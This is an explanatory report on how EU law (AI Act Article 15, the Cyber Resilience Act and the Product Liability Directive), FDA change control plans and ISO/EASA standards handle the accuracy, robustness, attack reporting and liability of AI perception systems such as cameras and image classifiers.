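Paragraph 1 requires the system to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The appropriate level depends on the product. A single test before release can't show that the system will stay at that level, because a new camera or a model update can change its outputs.

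Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Paragraph 3 requires makers to declare the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. A single overall percentage might satisfy paragraph 3, but Article 13 of the Act also requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that affect accuracy. A maker who knows that its detector misses most people in fog therefore has to tell customers.

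Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Makers may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. A system that keeps learning after its sale also needs protection against feedback loops. For example, a camera that learns from its own past labels could treat an early mistake as a correct example and repeat it.

Paragraph 5 covers attacks by outsiders, and names several kinds.

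| Attack | What the attacker does | Example of an exposed maker |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants misleading examples in the training data | One that collects pictures from the web |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with a component trained earlier | One that starts with a public model |
| Adversarial examples | Alters an input so that the model gets it wrong | One whose product accepts pictures from strangers |
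| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts private information, such as training data | One that puts the model on customers' phones |

The list ends with "model flaws", which the article does not define. Makers need measures against these attacks only "where appropriate", and the measures must suit the risks. Nobody can show that a large vision model has no adversarial examples, so a maker will have to argue that its safeguards are good enough for the product. Tests in which the attacker knows everything a real attacker could find out would support that argument far better than tests with random noise.

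*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that, in machine-learning research, unintended changes in a model's output can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes. Article 15 of the Act covers these two kinds of cause in separate paragraphs. A medical scan blurred by a patient's movement falls under paragraph 4, while one that a fraudster altered falls under paragraph 5, even if the model misreads both for much the same reason.

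### Which perception products are high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is through a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as identifying people by their faces. The second is through a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of such a product, or is itself the product, and the product's safety law requires an outside body to assess the product.

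The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A model used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In a lift, the definition would cover a camera that stops the doors from closing on a child, but normally not one that counts waiting passengers to shorten queues. The amendment also excludes products that need an outside assessment only because of radio interference, so Wi-Fi alone doesn't make a doorbell camera high-risk.

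| Product | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Software that looks for tumours in scans | High-risk, as a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Camera system that identifies people in a crowd | High-risk as a listed use, where the Act allows it at all |
| Camera that watches for cheating in exams | High-risk as a listed use |
| Face check that only confirms a customer's claimed identity | Outside the biometric uses on the list |
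| Pedestrian detector in a car, or runway detector in an aircraft | Covered mainly by vehicle or aviation law |
| Camera that stops a factory robot when a person approaches | Covered mainly by machinery law |
| Filter that blurs nude pictures in messages | Normally not high-risk |

Weapon detection is not on the list either. The list covers only particular uses, so it can leave out products that can do serious harm. A gun detector like Omnilert's, which can bring armed police to a school, would therefore seem to fall outside Article 15 in Europe, while a camera that watches for cheating has to comply.

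Article 15 applies indirectly to cars and aircraft. Article 109 of the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain vehicle rules, and Article 108 does the same for aviation. The July amendment extended this approach to machinery. The Commission must now add matching requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

If the maker of a high-risk product depends on another company's model, the two must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. A medical software company could use this requirement to demand notice before a cloud service replaces its model. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

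### Later dates and missing standards

The requirements for listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

The missing documents are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, authorities presume that a maker who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Without one, each maker has to justify the level it considers appropriate. The delay can also make assessment more expensive. Some product laws let makers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, but makers of high-risk AI products can do so only if they also follow standards or official specifications that cover all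 the AI requirements.

A maker that lawfully sold at least one unit of a product model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. The amendment leaves unclear whether retraining a perception model counts as such a change. A maker who fears that it does might keep an old perception model with known weaknesses on the market to avoid a new assessment, which would defeat part of the law's purpose.

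One new rule already makes the quality of some image classifiers a legal matter. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited the sale of image generators that can readily produce realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union lists content classifiers among the possible safeguards. Providers must also consider foreseeable ways of getting around their safeguards, so a nudity classifier that a user can defeat with a trivial edit would be weak evidence of compliance.

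### Reporting an attack

*Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) describes the Act as covering practically all network-enabled information technology products. The Act exempts some products that have their own security rules, including cars, medical devices and certified aviation equipment. It covers apps that customers download, and also software on the maker's own servers if the product needs that software for one of its functions. For example, a robot might send camera images to its maker's server to find out where to grip a part. Another company's general-purpose vision service is more like a bought-in component, and the maker must assess the risks of relying on it.

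Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and "actively exploited vulnerabilities", which are flaws that attackers are known to have used. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirms that this duty also covers products already on the market.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
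|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Notification with a first assessment | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available | Within a month after the 72-hour notification |

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers report once, through a single online platform. The report goes to a national incident response team and normally to ENISA at the same time.

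If a manufacturer becomes aware of an attack at 9 a.m. on Monday, the warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The 14-day period starts once there is a remedy. Retraining a model could take weeks, but switching off the affected feature might count as a mitigation and start the period sooner.

The Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. Under this guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding and that the platform doesn't record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. Manufacturers therefore need their own records to show that they reported in time. As of July, according to the same page, the Official Journal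 had not yet cited any harmonised standard for this Act either.

That initial assessment is hard to make for a perception model. When a user complains that an app failed to blur a picture, the maker usually can't tell an attack from an ordinary miss if the feature sends no data back from the phone. The duty to report depends on what the maker knows, so makers of the most private products may file the fewest reports, however often people attack those products.

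### Is an adversarial example an "actively exploited vulnerability"?

Under the Act, a vulnerability is a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. According to ENISA, it counts as actively exploited once there is reliable evidence that someone with malicious intent has used it against a system without the owner's permission.

A model's tendency to misread altered pictures fits the first definition fairly well. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles) lists adversarial attacks among the AI-specific vulnerabilities that makers of high-risk systems should consider. The AI Act also treats adversarial examples as attacks on such vulnerabilities. Whether a particular case must be reported depends on who used the weakness and where.

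| Event | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers fool the nudity filter on their own phone | No | No malicious actor |
| A customer copies the model file from their own phone | Probably not | The phone's owner allowed it |
| A dark picture gets past the filter by chance | No | Nobody exploited anything |
| A harasser sends altered pictures that get past strangers' filters | Arguably | Malicious use of a weakness on other people's phones |
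| A fraudster uses altered pictures to pass a bank's identity check | Probably | Malicious use of a weakness against the bank's system |

A serious objection is that the harasser's case may not involve an actively exploited vulnerability. *Actively exploited vulnerability*, a reference page on the Act, describes such a flaw as one that a malicious actor uses to breach the security of users or other people. The harasser was allowed to send a message and gained no access to the phone, so the unwanted picture, though harmful, is perhaps not a breach of security. Defeating an identity check, by contrast, is a breach in the ordinary sense, because the check exists to keep impostors out. The filter's maker could reply that the blur is a comfort feature, but that would be hard to reconcile with advertising it as protection for children.

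The law is probably best read as treating an adversarial example as a security breach when it defeats a function meant to protect someone, regardless of the method of attack. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively. Given the 24-hour deadline, a maker would do well to decide in advance which of its model's failures it will treat as security breaches.

The reporting form may also fit such attacks poorly. ENISA's fields for a vulnerability include its number, if it has one, in public catalogues of software flaws. Those catalogues mostly describe faults in particular pieces of code, whereas a model's weakness is spread over millions of parameters.

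From December 2027, manufacturers also may not sell covered products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions, so an attack that works only in a laboratory doesn't qualify. Without that limit, the rule would ban nearly every product with a camera and a neural network, because someone could fool the model. The altered pictures that fooled SafetyCore reached a phone through an ordinary messaging app, so they come much closer to meeting the definition.

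Manufacturers will also have to fix vulnerabilities in proportion to their risk and, where technically feasible, release security updates separately from changes in function. Separating the two is easy when the fix is a few lines of code, but will often be impossible for perception models, because retraining a model to resist an attack also changes its output for some ordinary images. Manufacturers could at least release the retrained model without unrelated new features.

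A high-risk AI product that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if its declaration of conformity covers them. It still has to meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements.

### Who pays for the harm

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. However, according to the new directive's recitals, a substantial modification by software update counts as a new release, so such an update could bring an old camera under the new rules.

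The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or loss of private property or data. Someone who loses a sale because an app wrongly locks their account would not normally get compensation under these rules.

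A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts judge this, they must consider the effect of any ability the product has to learn after release. A maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The traditional defence that the defect did not exist at the time of sale no longer works if the defect came from an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

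It is less clear how courts will treat a model that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a robot lawnmower's camera fails to detect a child once in 100,000 encounters, and the mower injures a child it missed. A court might find the mower defective because it had no bumper sensor to stop the blade, but the miss alone does not prove a defect, since no camera detects everything. The directive sets no acceptable miss rate. It does help claimants in technically complex cases by letting a court order the maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the maker refuses.

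A breach of the AI Act can also count against the maker, because courts presume a product was defective if it fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The maker then has to rebut that presumption. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. If someone puts a sticker on a wall to blind a defective security robot, the maker can still owe full compensation to the person the robot hits. The maker is also liable for defects in the components it chose, including a free public model.

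### Approving an update before it exists

US medical device law has a specific answer to the problem of changing models. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve certain future changes in advance, as part of a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance on plans for AI software, which it finalized in December 2024, the FDA recommends three parts:

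- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the way customers receive the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another.

Suppose a company sells software that finds tumours in scans from one brand of scanner. Its plan might allow retraining for two more brands if the new version finds at least 92% of tumours on each brand and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If the new version meets both conditions, the company can release it without another submission. A version that finds 94% of tumours on one brand but 90% on the other fails, so the company can't release it under the plan. A plan can't change the device's intended use, so the company couldn't use one to extend software approved for lungs to livers.

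The arrangement makes the manufacturer choose its test before knowing the result. The protection this gives depends on the test. A plan that required only higher average performance could approve a version that does worse for one group of patients. A careful plan would set limits for each scanner and patient group, and would also limit the number of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

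The EU's AI Act has a similar rule, but only for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. These systems do not need another assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one. The FDA's plans can also cover updates that the manufacturer trains in its own laboratory, which is how most perception models change.

### Engineering standards that give a method

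Carmakers can use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It supplements two older standards: ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough. A failure to detect a pedestrian usually falls under ISO 21448, because no part has broken.

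The specification describes how engineers should derive requirements for the model from the vehicle's safety goals, choose data, train and test the model, and monitor it on the road. The results go into a safety case. Engineers have to show, for example, that the training data covers the conditions in which the car will drive. The specification does not state what share of pedestrians a detector must find. A single figure would hardly suit both a parking camera at walking pace and a motorway system, but without one, two makers can follow the same method and set very different targets.

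The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the process in more detail in a 2024 concept paper, which covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The paper adds steps for managing the data and checking the training to the usual software development sequence. Engineers verify the trained model, then verify it again after converting it for the aircraft's computer. The second check would catch errors introduced by quantization, which a test on the original model would miss. The paper assumes that the model stops learning before approval. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications to bring the AI Act's requirements into aviation.

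Aviation does have strict numbers, but they apply to the aircraft's systems. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight. No maker can test a perception model for that long, so engineers have to design the aircraft such that a wrong answer from the model is not enough to cause a catastrophe. The model can then be given a failure-rate target that testing can verify.
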